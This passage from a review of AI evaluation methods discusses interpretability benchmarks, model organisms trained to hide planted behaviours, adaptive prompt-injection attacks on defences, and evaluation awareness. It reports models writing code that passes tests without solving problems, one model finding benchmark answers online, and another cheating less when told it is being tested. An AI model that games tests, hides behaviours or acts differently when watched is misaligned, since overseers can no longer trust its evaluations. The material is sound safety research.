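| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, before the gap is unlikely to be noise. If a test's standard deviation is *s*, the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of *s*√2. Chanin estimated *s* from only five runs, so the usual multiplier of 1.96 for 95% confidence is too small, and the *t* distribution with four degrees of freedom gives 2.776 instead:

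$$|\Delta|^{*}=t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt{2}\approx 2.776\times 1.414\times s\approx 3.93\,s$$

Suppose one SAE scores 0.35 on SCR with 500 features removed and another scores 0.40. The threshold is 0.086 (3.93 × 0.022), so the gap of 0.05 is too small to show that the second SAE is better. On sae-probes with five features, the same gap would be about six times that benchmark's threshold.

Running each SAE several times and averaging lowers the threshold. Chanin replaces √2 with √(2/*S*) for *S* runs and uses 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. With five runs per SAE, this formula gives about 1.46*s*, or 0.032 for the SCR example, and the gap of 0.05 becomes reliable. (Chanin's text puts the multiplier for five runs at about 1.0, which is lower than the formula gives.)

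These thresholds show whether two particular SAEs differ, but not whether one design is better than another. Retraining the same design from a different random seed produces a different SAE, so Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On nine of 34 SAEBench scores, a different variant did best with each seed. That is fewer than the about 13 expected if the best variant were random each time. Chanin offers the result only as an illustration.

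The choice of variant had little effect on most scores, which is a better sign of trouble. It accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of the 34, a level that noise alone would almost never reach. Four of the seven were basic measures, mostly of reconstruction, and the others were two versions of sae-probes and one RAVEL score. Chanin blames the tests, but the four variants may be about equally good, in which case an accurate test wouldn't separate them either. The tests agreed more on how to rank very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, than on how to rank similar ones, where it was 0.08. In search, language models' relevance judgments were also weaker at ranking similar systems.

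More seriously, SCR and TPP can give a barely trained SAE a higher score than a finished one. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and tested them repeatedly during training. With 50 or more features removed, both scores fell over training for all four SAEs. SCR also fell for two of the four at its standard setting of ten features, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens. Reconstruction, probing and autointerp scores kept rising over the same period.

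Chanin also made two broken SAEs to see which tests would detect them. One had random weights and a threshold set so that it activated as many features per token as a real SAE. The other was a real SAE with its decoder directions shuffled, so that each feature wrote another feature's direction into the model.

| Test | Real SAE | Random weights | Shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.744 | 0.857 |
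| sae-probes | 0.881 | 0.745 | 0.881 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 | 0.290 |
| SCR | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Random weights achieve a probing score of 0.74, so that score is less impressive than it looks. The shuffled SAE got full marks on both probing tests and on autointerp because these tests use only the encoder. It would be useless for steering, which depends on the decoder. Chanin recommends sae-probes as the most reliable test and advises against SCR and TPP, but anyone following this advice would still need RAVEL or a similar test to check the decoder.

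### Artificial activations with known features

A test can be free of noise and still measure the wrong thing. To find out whether a score reflects how good an SAE is, researchers need SAEs whose quality they already know, which requires activations whose true features they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate such activations without using a language model at all. They choose 16,384 directions *d* in a space with 768 dimensions and build each activation by adding up the directions of the features that are active:

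$$a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$$

The strength *c* is zero for inactive features, and about 34 features are active at a time. The constant *b* is the same for every activation. Only 768 directions can be at right angles to each other in a 768-dimensional space, so the features overlap, as they seem to in real models. Some features tend to occur together. Others form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and "dog" and "bird" can't both be active.

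The SAE sees only the activations. Two scores then compare what it learned with the truth. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. A matching algorithm pairs the SAE's decoder directions *w* with true ones so that their overall similarity is as high as possible, and MCC is the average similarity of the *m* pairs:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{(i,j)}\left|w_j^{\top}d_i\right|$$

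The other score, F1, measures whether SAE features activate when the true features do. It treats each SAE feature as a detector for the true feature whose direction is closest to its own. If a true feature is active in 100 cases and the SAE feature is active in 120, with 90 in common, precision is 90/120 and recall is 90/100, which gives an F1 of 0.82. Researchers need both scores. Shuffling the decoder's directions among the SAE features would leave MCC unchanged, because the same directions would still be present, but F1 would fall sharply.

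No SAE design recovered the features perfectly, and the best F1, from a Matryoshka SAE, was about 0.88. Ordinary probes trained with the true labels reached 0.974, so probes beat SAEs here as they had on real models. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, these SAEs' reconstruction improved but their MCC and F1 fell, because they used the overlap to fit the data without learning the features that had produced it.

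Chanin's audit used these artificial activations to check some of the SAEBench tests. He trained 35 SAEs on them and compared each test's ranking of the SAEs with MCC's. Sparse probing with 16 features did fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 depending on the task. On the easiest task, though, almost all the SAEs scored above 0.99, so the scores didn't separate the better ones. TPP's correlation was about zero at its standard setting. SCR's was 0.65 with ten features removed and −0.64 with 500. Even at the standard setting of ten, SCR ranked 11 of the 35 trained SAEs above a perfect one that Chanin had built from the true features.

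SynthSAEBench can't show how well an SAE works on a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every feature is a direction, which may be false for some concepts, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to work elsewhere. This argument works only if the artificial data are no harder than real data. They estimate that their features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a small Gemma model. If Gemma has far fewer features, an SAE could fail on SynthSAEBench and still do well on Gemma.

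### Planted behaviours

AuditBench also supplies known answers, in real language models with planted behaviours, which researchers call "model organisms". It has 56 of these models, covering every combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them. To plant a behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, and others on 40,000 documents describing invented evaluations in which the model had shown it. To stop the models confessing, they trained some only to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and also trained others on examples of confessions to avoid.

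The table shows how much the success rate changed when the AI investigator had a white-box tool as well as ordinary chat. The figures are percentage points, averaged over five tools.

| How the behaviour was planted | Imitated discreet answers | Also learned to avoid confessions |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 | −3.5 |
| Conversations | roughly no change | −3.8 |

Researchers would conclude that white-box tools help if they tested only the models in the top left cell, but that the tools are a hindrance if they tested either group on the right.

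The best tool overall was a black-box one in which a second language model wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text, outside the chat format. This raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, and to more than 80% for models trained on documents, perhaps because it prompts them to produce text like those documents. It helped little with the hardest group, models that were trained on conversations and had also learned to avoid confessing. In that group, nine of 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

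An AuditBench score depends on the investigator as well as the tool, even though the correct answer is known. One planted behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving them. The investigator saw SAE features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but it kept asking general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. In two thirds of runs, investigators that could use plain-text continuation without a second model's help never tried it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might use the tools better.

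The answer key is also incomplete. An investigator gets no credit for finding a real fault that the underlying model already had, just as a search engine gets no credit for returning a relevant document that no assessor has judged.

AuditBench models differ in how strongly they show their behaviour, so some might be easy to audit simply because the behaviour is obvious. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless quirks in two small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, usually within six percentage points.

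The tools' success still varied widely, and the training method that made a quirk easiest to find often differed from one quirk or model to another. The most realistic of the seven methods incorporated the quirk into the preference data used in the model's original training. Quirks planted this way were almost always among the hardest to find with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

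Quirks were even harder to find in models that had acquired them indirectly. Szablewski and colleagues trained new "student" models of a different type on the answers of models that already had a quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in the students. One possible reason is that the original training texts were written in an unnatural style, which left traces in the activations, while the students were trained only on their teachers' ordinary prose.

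Changing the order of the training data made little difference, so the variation was probably not just luck, although the researchers checked this only for the cake quirk. Their models had about a billion parameters, and larger models with more dangerous behaviours may give different results. The tools also worked best when they could compare the model with its state before the quirk was added, which an auditor of a new commercial model often won't have.

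Mixing unrelated text into the training data did not reliably make a quirk harder to find, although some earlier work had suggested it would. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. Benchmark builders therefore can't assume that a mixed dataset gives a harder or more realistic test.

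### Checking that planted models are realistic

Training a model on one narrow behaviour can damage its other abilities. One of Zhong and colleagues' Pando models, which had not been trained to give explanations, gave no reasoning when asked to explain a decision about a car. Asking such a model about its decisions is a weak baseline, partly because the training removed its ability to answer.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that researchers check for this damage by comparing the planted model with the one they started from. Besides how often the planted behaviour appears, with and without its trigger, they measure:

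- general knowledge, and the quality of answers in ordinary chat
- whether a language model can tell the two models' written reasoning apart, where 50% accuracy means that it can't
- whether the difference between the two models' activations on unrelated text gives the behaviour away.

All 11 earlier studies they list measured how often the behaviour appeared, but none fully measured chat quality. They list AuditBench as measuring only the behaviour, although that paper (Sheshadri et al.) also reports checks of whether the models still followed instructions.

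When Wang, Bau and Wallace applied these checks to 80 Pando models, the models' chat scores were 86% of the original model's and their score for natural reasoning was 47%. Retraining them with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, repaired much of the damage. After retraining, the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model's intermediate activations point towards, improved most on the models whose knowledge and chat quality had recovered most.

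Among 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also revealed more about the planted quirk in those with better general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76. A damaged model can therefore make a tool look worse than it is, whereas the usual worry is that planted behaviours make tools look better.

Wang and colleagues then built 163 models with planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. DPO preserved more of the original model than training on example answers did. Adding general chat data made the models' reasoning less natural, because the models copied the style of that data. The best results came from moving a trained model's weights part of the way back towards the original:

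$$W=(1-q)\,W_{\text{original}}+q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

For one model with an age bias, a *q* of 0.8 kept the bias at full strength while its other abilities recovered. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak.

The checks don't show in which direction a benchmark is wrong. Among models with the race bias, a tool similar to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more medical knowledge. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those with better chat quality. All of these results are correlations. Wang and colleagues also warn that people could train models to pass the checks without making the models more realistic.

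The check on activations could also skew a benchmark. It rejects models whose activations reveal the behaviour, which are the models a white-box tool would succeed on. If natural misbehaviour sometimes leaves similar traces, a benchmark that excludes every such model will understate how well white-box tools work.

Researchers don't know what an ordinarily trained model has learned, so they have no answer to score a tool against. Planting a specific behaviour gives them one, but they can't be sure that ordinary training would have produced the same behaviour in the same form. Better training methods reduce this problem but can't remove it, because checking planted behaviours against natural ones would require natural ones whose causes are already known.

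### Predicting natural behaviour

Researchers can partly avoid this dilemma by asking experimentally testable questions about an ordinary model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find what causes it.

In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some animation code containing this function:

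`function randomNum(max, min) { return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min; }`

In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma said that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9. It actually returns numbers from 2 to 11, because it adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9. When the investigating AI renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of doing the arithmetic.

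Each such experiment supplies a claim with a known answer, for example that renaming the parameters would change Gemma's description. The claim counts as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. Karvonen and colleagues exclude claims where the change fell in between. With 30 responses to each version of the prompt, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points, so this exclusion removes many claims that chance might have mislabelled.

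To test a tool, Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model a conversation and a claim and asked how likely the claim was to be true. They then repeated this, letting the model use the tool up to five times. The tool's score is how much the predictions improved over those made without it, so the test includes a comparison with a black-box baseline.

The team tried SAEs, activation oracles and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and none of the three produced any gain. Members of the team had helped invent two of these tools, so they had little reason to want this result. The result held for two main target models and for predictors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The team also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

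The tools affected the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that the claim was about, but almost never connected the two. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

This may explain why the same tools do better on planted behaviours. A model with a secret word may have that word active even when nothing in the conversation mentions it, so an auditor can look for concepts that seem out of place. In the `randomNum` case, the cause was visible in the prompt, and the difficulty was recognising that it mattered.

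CHIVE avoids part of the identifiability problem by scoring only predictions of what an edit would change. Two different accounts of Gemma's inner workings get the same score if they predict the same effect. That is reasonable if the purpose is to predict behaviour, but a high score wouldn't show that a tool had found the right mechanism.

Nobody knows the best possible score on the test, because some effects may be impossible to predict without trying the edit. The test also excludes tools that change activations, such as steering, because they could run something close to the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviours with a clear cause that a change to the prompt could reveal, and researchers can investigate those without an interpretability tool.

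The predictor also receives a ready-made claim, whereas some researchers value these tools mainly for suggesting explanations that nobody had considered. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had done this, and found that Claude Opus could guess the explanation in each from a description of the behaviour alone. Four cases are too few to settle the matter, but they show that claims about finding new hypotheses need a black-box baseline as well.

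### Which substitute comes closest

CHIVE's experiments are the closest equivalent to relevance judgments for tools meant to explain real models. The answers come from how the model responds to edits, so they don't depend on one person's opinion or on how a behaviour was planted, and another team can check them by repeating the edits. Sets of planted behaviours also have reliable answers, but the ranking of tools changes with the training method far more than the ranking of search engines changed with the assessor.

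Nobody has yet shown that CHIVE ranks tools stably, because the three tools tested all added nothing, which leaves no ranking to check. Once a tool does help, researchers could repeat the check that Voorhees made for TREC. They would build two sets of claims, using different prompts and different AI investigators, and see whether both sets rank the tools in the same order. CHIVE already works with several investigators and more than one source of prompts.

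SynthSAEBench gives the steadiest ranking of SAE designs. Its scores hardly vary between seeds, and Matryoshka SAEs remained the best at finding features through nearly all the changes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made to the artificial data. That ranking holds only for artificial data, so a new design also needs to do well on sae-probes and RAVEL, which use real activations. RAVEL would detect a broken decoder that sae-probes misses.

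None of these substitutes covers the questions for which safety researchers most need white-box tools. For example, Anthropic's system cards describe using such tools to look for signs that a model has detected that it is being tested but doesn't mention it. A planted version of this behaviour may be unrealistic, and a change to the prompt may not isolate it. A tool that does well on CHIVE would deserve more trust on such a question, but researchers would still have no known answer to check its results against.

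## Fixed test sets and targets that adapt

A model that detects a test may behave differently in it, and then even a perfect answer key gives a false picture of the model. Search researchers rarely have this problem. They can reuse a test collection for decades because the engines they test do not change in response to it. That assumption can fail in three ways:

- **Researchers overfit to the test set.** They keep the designs that score well on it, so scores rise faster than quality does.
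- **An adversary adapts to a defence.** Attackers who know how a filter works look for inputs that it misses, and a list of last year's attacks doesn't include those.
- **A model recognises the test.** It then behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use.

New questions of the same type solve the first problem but not the other two, because an attacker can adapt again and a model can recognise a new test as easily as an old one.

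Overfitting occurs wherever people share a test, and it is partly why Parry and colleagues argue that search collections expire. Attacks can overfit too, and researchers have often tested attacks on image classifiers against the same two well-known defences. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) report in *RobustBench* that the best attack on one of these defences was only 0.03 percentage points ahead of the second best, and they suspect that some attacks now fit those two defences in particular.

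Language models make the problem worse because they can read the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes how answers to a public benchmark leak into papers, blog posts and code repositories, where a model searching the web can find them. In some runs, Claude Opus 4.6 also identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers, so the three problems can overlap.

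### Adversaries in search

Search engines have adversaries too. Website owners have long filled pages with popular search words to rank higher, and search companies have changed their engines in response. Test collections leave out most of this back-and-forth. Robust04 consists of news articles, whose writers had little reason to mislead a search engine. A collection of web pages may contain spam, but that spam was written for the engines of the time and doesn't change in response to a new one.

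Researchers who only want to know which search engine best recognises relevant articles can reasonably ignore spam. Spam is harder to ignore when a language model judges relevance, because misleading text can then corrupt the ground truth as well as the ranking.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine language models with TREC assessors. The passages that models wrongly accepted as relevant often contained the words of the query. To test whether the words alone were responsible, the researchers inserted the query into passages of 100 random words, which should always be graded 0. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these passages the top grade.

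On ordinary passages, GPT-4 had agreed with the assessors about as well as people agree with each other, so the usual check had not revealed this weakness. The nonsense passages misled GPT-4o much less. In general, models made more mistakes when the query words were inserted into real but irrelevant passages, though they usually graded these as only slightly relevant. All nine models are now old, and current ones may be harder to mislead. But high agreement on ordinary text still wouldn't show how well a judge grades text written to score highly.

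### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Search engines can still be usefully compared on a spam-free collection, but a defence has no purpose without attackers. Researchers have studied this problem most thoroughly in image classifiers. A classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a cat may label it a dog after changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice. Researchers set a limit on the size of the change and define the classifier's robust accuracy as the share of images it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within that limit.

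For large networks, nobody can check every permitted change. Researchers instead run attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change, and count the images on which all of them fail:

$$\hat{R}(A)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}s_a(i)$$

*A* is the set of attacks, *N* is the number of images, and *s* is 1 if the classifier still labels image *i* correctly after attack *a* and 0 otherwise. Adding an attack to *A* can turn a 1 into a 0 but never the reverse, so the measured score can only fall or stay the same. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, which is the value the formula would give if *A* included every permitted change.

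Suppose a classifier labels ten images correctly and researchers try three attacks on it.

| Attack added | Images on which it succeeds | Images that survive all attacks so far | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 7 | 70% |
| Second | 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Third | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 30% |

The classifier looks fairly robust after two attacks, but the third halves its score, and a fourth might reduce it to zero. Individually, the three attacks leave 70%, 70% and 60% of the images correctly labelled. Averaging these figures to get 67% would overstate the classifier's robustness, because a real attacker can try all three attacks on each image and keep whichever works.

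Search scores have a similar weakness, because they depend on which documents the organisers put in the pool. But search developers tend to have more reason to correct the errors. An engine that finds relevant documents outside the pool scores too low, so its developers benefit from asking for more judging. An unusual defence may score too high because the standard attacks don't suit it, and its inventors gain nothing by looking for better attacks. Judging more documents can also raise one engine's score and lower another's, whereas trying more attacks never raises a defence's score.

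This makes weak attacks even more tempting than weak baselines. An author who tunes an attack badly gets a better result for the defence, and a reader can't tell from the score whether the defence is strong or the attack was poor. Some researchers instead prove that no permitted change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. These proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but according to Croce and colleagues the bound is often far too low.

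### RobustBench and its critics

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, to get upper bounds on accuracy under attack that are as low as reasonable computing allows. Its standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the classifier still labels correctly after the earlier ones. Three are white-box attacks that use the classifier's gradients, which show how small changes to each pixel affect the output. The fourth is a black-box attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. None of the four needs tuning, so nobody can weaken them by choosing poor settings.

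The organisers run AutoAttack themselves on each submitted model, much as Lin wanted a search leaderboard to run submitted code. A defence's developers can temporarily list a score without supplying the model, but the organisers mark it as unverified and may remove it. Almost all the defences scored lower under AutoAttack than in their original papers. An earlier website, RobustML, relied on volunteers to attack the listed defences, and too few did. The search database evaluatIR.org had also depended on voluntary contributions.

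A fixed set of attacks misses some weaknesses, and RobustBench checks for signs of this. A white-box attack, which has full access to a classifier, should do at least as well as a black-box attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs. If the black-box attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 percentage points after the white-box attacks have finished, the gradients used in the white-box attacks were probably misleading. RobustBench then flags the entry as possibly needing adaptive evaluation, in which researchers design attacks for that particular defence.

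Croce and colleagues added the flag because of one case. A defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, but AutoAttack measured 18.5%, and a simple adaptive attack reduced the score to 7.4%, which is still only an upper bound on the defence's true robust accuracy.

RobustBench also excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness, or solve an optimisation problem for each image. These designs often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier much safer. Excluding them makes the ranking more reliable, but it also leaves out any that do make classifiers much safer.

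Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, object that the permitted changes are unrealistically large. They attacked an ordinary classifier of small photographs and added a simple detector for altered images. Without the detector, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image, but only 0.3% of its altered images also escaped detection. Two older attacks also fooled the classifier on every image, and 41% and 47% of their altered images escaped detection. An attack that scores no better on RobustBench's measure can therefore be much more dangerous to a system with a detector.

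However, their own experiment is a static test. None of the attacks was adapted to the detector, so the 0.3% doesn't show what an attacker who knew about it could achieve.

RobustBench also ranks defences at a single size of change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the smallest change that causes a mistake on each image, which gives the robust accuracy at every size. When they recalculated AutoAttack's ranking for different sizes, 17 of 20 classifiers moved by at least five places under one common measure of size. The ranking also depends on the measure used, as the classifier that ranked first with a limit on the change to each pixel came 16th of 20 with a limit on the change to the whole image.

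Scionis and colleagues also chose combinations of attacks to fit budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. They tested these on 13 classifiers that they had not used to choose the attacks, with three ways of measuring the size of the change to an image. At the sizes AutoAttack usually uses, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack in 28 of the 39 comparisons. But it did so in only 5 of the 13 comparisons that limited the change to each pixel, which is the measure RobustBench uses most. AutoAttack therefore remains a good standard test where people mostly use it.

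More queries can only lower a defence's score, so Scionis and colleagues suggest that if a new defence already does worse after 4,000 queries than an established one does after 12,000, researchers can reject it without running the remaining queries. This is a sensible screening rule, but it compares two upper bounds on robustness, and a better attack on the established defence could reverse the order. Also, all their attacks use gradients, so a defence that hides its gradients can score too high. RobustBench's black-box attack might expose such a defence.

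### Adaptive attacks on language models

Fixed attacks also make defences for language models look better than they are. Prompt injection hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent retrieves, such as a web page. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against fixed attacks and attacks that adapt to the defence. For each defence, it recorded the highest success rate that any attack achieved.

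| Model | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.7% | 41.8% | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | not given here | not given here | 11.5 |
| Average of the two | | | 15.8 |

Adaptation may not explain the whole increase. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but He and colleagues ran the more resource-intensive adaptive attacks on only 40 cases, which they had selected as vulnerable. Comparing both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases would separate the effect of adaptation from the effect of choosing easier targets. The sample is also small enough that, for a single defence, a success rate of about 42% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

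He and colleagues propose their own defence, so a large gap for existing defences helps their argument. They report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded against it more than 10% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a test with fixed attacks would be, but it covers only the attacks they tried.

### Models that recognise a test

With evaluation awareness, the model itself changes, so no attacker is needed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured evaluation awareness while testing whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. A second language model played the user and made up the results of the assistant's actions.

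The institute had started from Petri, a free tool for such simulations, but its situations were often implausible. The second model would invent suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results. The researchers therefore gave the simulation a detailed set of instructions and tools copied from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They then measured awareness in three ways:

- They searched the transcripts for any mention by the model that it might be in a test.
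- They showed the model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test.
- They loaded a finished transcript as if the model had just taken part in it, then asked whether it had been a test.

A model may become suspicious because the setting looks fake or because the task is unusual. To separate these causes, the researchers took tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code and reran them in the simulation, so that only the setting differed. When asked to pick out the simulated version, the best model was right 62% of the time and most did worse than guessing, so the setting was fairly convincing. But the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real work, often because the stakes were unusually high.

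More realistic tools can't remove this second type of suspicion. The suspicion matters less if the model would be equally suspicious of the same task in real use, because the model's behaviour in the test would still be representative.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never said this, but the researchers couldn't read its reasoning. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. Like a robustness score, this result covers only the scenarios they tried, and a model might sabotage research only when confident that nobody would catch it.

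Evaluation awareness has since become more common. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months. The newest system-card evidence is on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. In Anthropic's audits, an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means the tools linked the awareness to a specific choice the model made.

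In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema notes that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures depend on white-box readings that nobody can check against a known answer, and they aren't comparable with the institute's, which count what the models wrote. The main criticism cheema makes is that the system card gives little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

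One way to find out is to tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice tried this with Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The comparison uses one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

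In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, and all six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling the models they were being tested made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured changed their scores substantially. A false description of the test's purpose moved the scores the opposite way from a true one. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

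The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added announced a test and also mentioned agent behaviour, which may have hinted at what the test measured. If so, researchers should record both whether a model mentions a test and what it takes the test to measure.

Evaluation awareness is harder to allow for than a missing attack. Leaving out an attack can only make a defence look too good, so the measured score is still an upper bound on its robustness. But a model that recognises a test may look safer or less safe than it is, so its score gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on its safety.

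### What the remedies give up

Organisers can keep a test set secret and run the submitted systems themselves. This limits overfitting and keeps scores comparable while the questions stay secret, although people can still learn a little about them from each published score. But outsiders can't check secret labels. Parry and colleagues could test one assessor's judgments against other people's only because the collection was public. Secrecy also does little to prevent evaluation awareness, since a model can detect an artificial setting without having seen the questions before.

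Replacing the questions regularly limits both overfitting and leaks, but the new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Voorhees's rule that scores from two collections are not comparable also applies to two editions of a safety test. Organisers can restore part of the comparison by running several old systems on the new edition and checking whether they still rank in the same order. RobustBench can do this because it collects the models. If a better standard attack appears, the organisers can run it on the defences they hold. The scores may fall even though the defences are unchanged, but the new ranking will be fair. Safety testers may not be able to do the same once a company has withdrawn an old model.

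A living benchmark replaces its questions automatically. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) describes one called BRIE, which tests AI systems that answer doctors' questions about patients' records. A language model writes questions and answers from real records with the patients' identities removed. Physicians reviewed 675 of these once to check the generator, and the researchers kept 508. The generator can then produce new questions from new records without another review. When the researchers ran it on hospital admissions from two years later, the new set was about as difficult as the old one.

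Similar difficulty is encouraging, but it doesn't show that both editions would rank systems in the same order. The physicians had judged 83.7% of the original questions clinically relevant. If that rate held for the new questions, about one in six would be irrelevant, and no physician would remove them. The generator also uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the nine models Cahoon and colleagues tested, so BRIE could have the same circularity as relevance judgments from a language model. Any advantage this gave Gemini was not enough to put it first, since Claude Opus 4.7 found 78% of the reference facts and Gemini found 73%.

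BRIE suits a task in which the main danger is that models memorise old questions, since patients' records don't adapt to the model that reads them. A living benchmark for defences would need new attacks as well as new questions, and one for safety behaviour would need situations that the model can't easily distinguish from real use.

The institute's more realistic simulation is one way to create such situations, but improving it between models makes their results harder to compare. A fall in misbehaviour could come from the new model or the new simulation, so researchers also have to test the older model in the new simulation.

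AI companies could also limit what models learn about tests. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (2026), Cam proposes removing details of specific evaluations and training environments from the training text of potentially dangerous models. The case for this is mostly conceptual so far, and experiments are under way. Filtering might stop a model from recognising a particular benchmark, but the institute's models became suspicious of the stakes, which a filter wouldn't hide. Filtering would also complicate comparisons over time, because a filtered model and its unfiltered predecessor would have different knowledge of the same test.

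## Live user experiments and evaluation inside AI laboratories

Even a secret, up-to-date test set can poorly predict how a system will perform with real users. Search and recommender companies can check for this with A/B tests. AI companies have begun similar checks for safety, but they can't simply copy the method.

### Offline scores and live results

Even large companies can't try every idea on their users. *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (Gruson, Chandar and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from Spotify, where researchers could test about 200 ideas a week offline but only about five in A/B tests. An A/B test may take several weeks, and each idea first needs code good enough for the live service. Bad recommendations may also drive users away. Companies therefore use offline scores to decide which ideas to test on users, and they need to know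 how often those scores pick the right ones.

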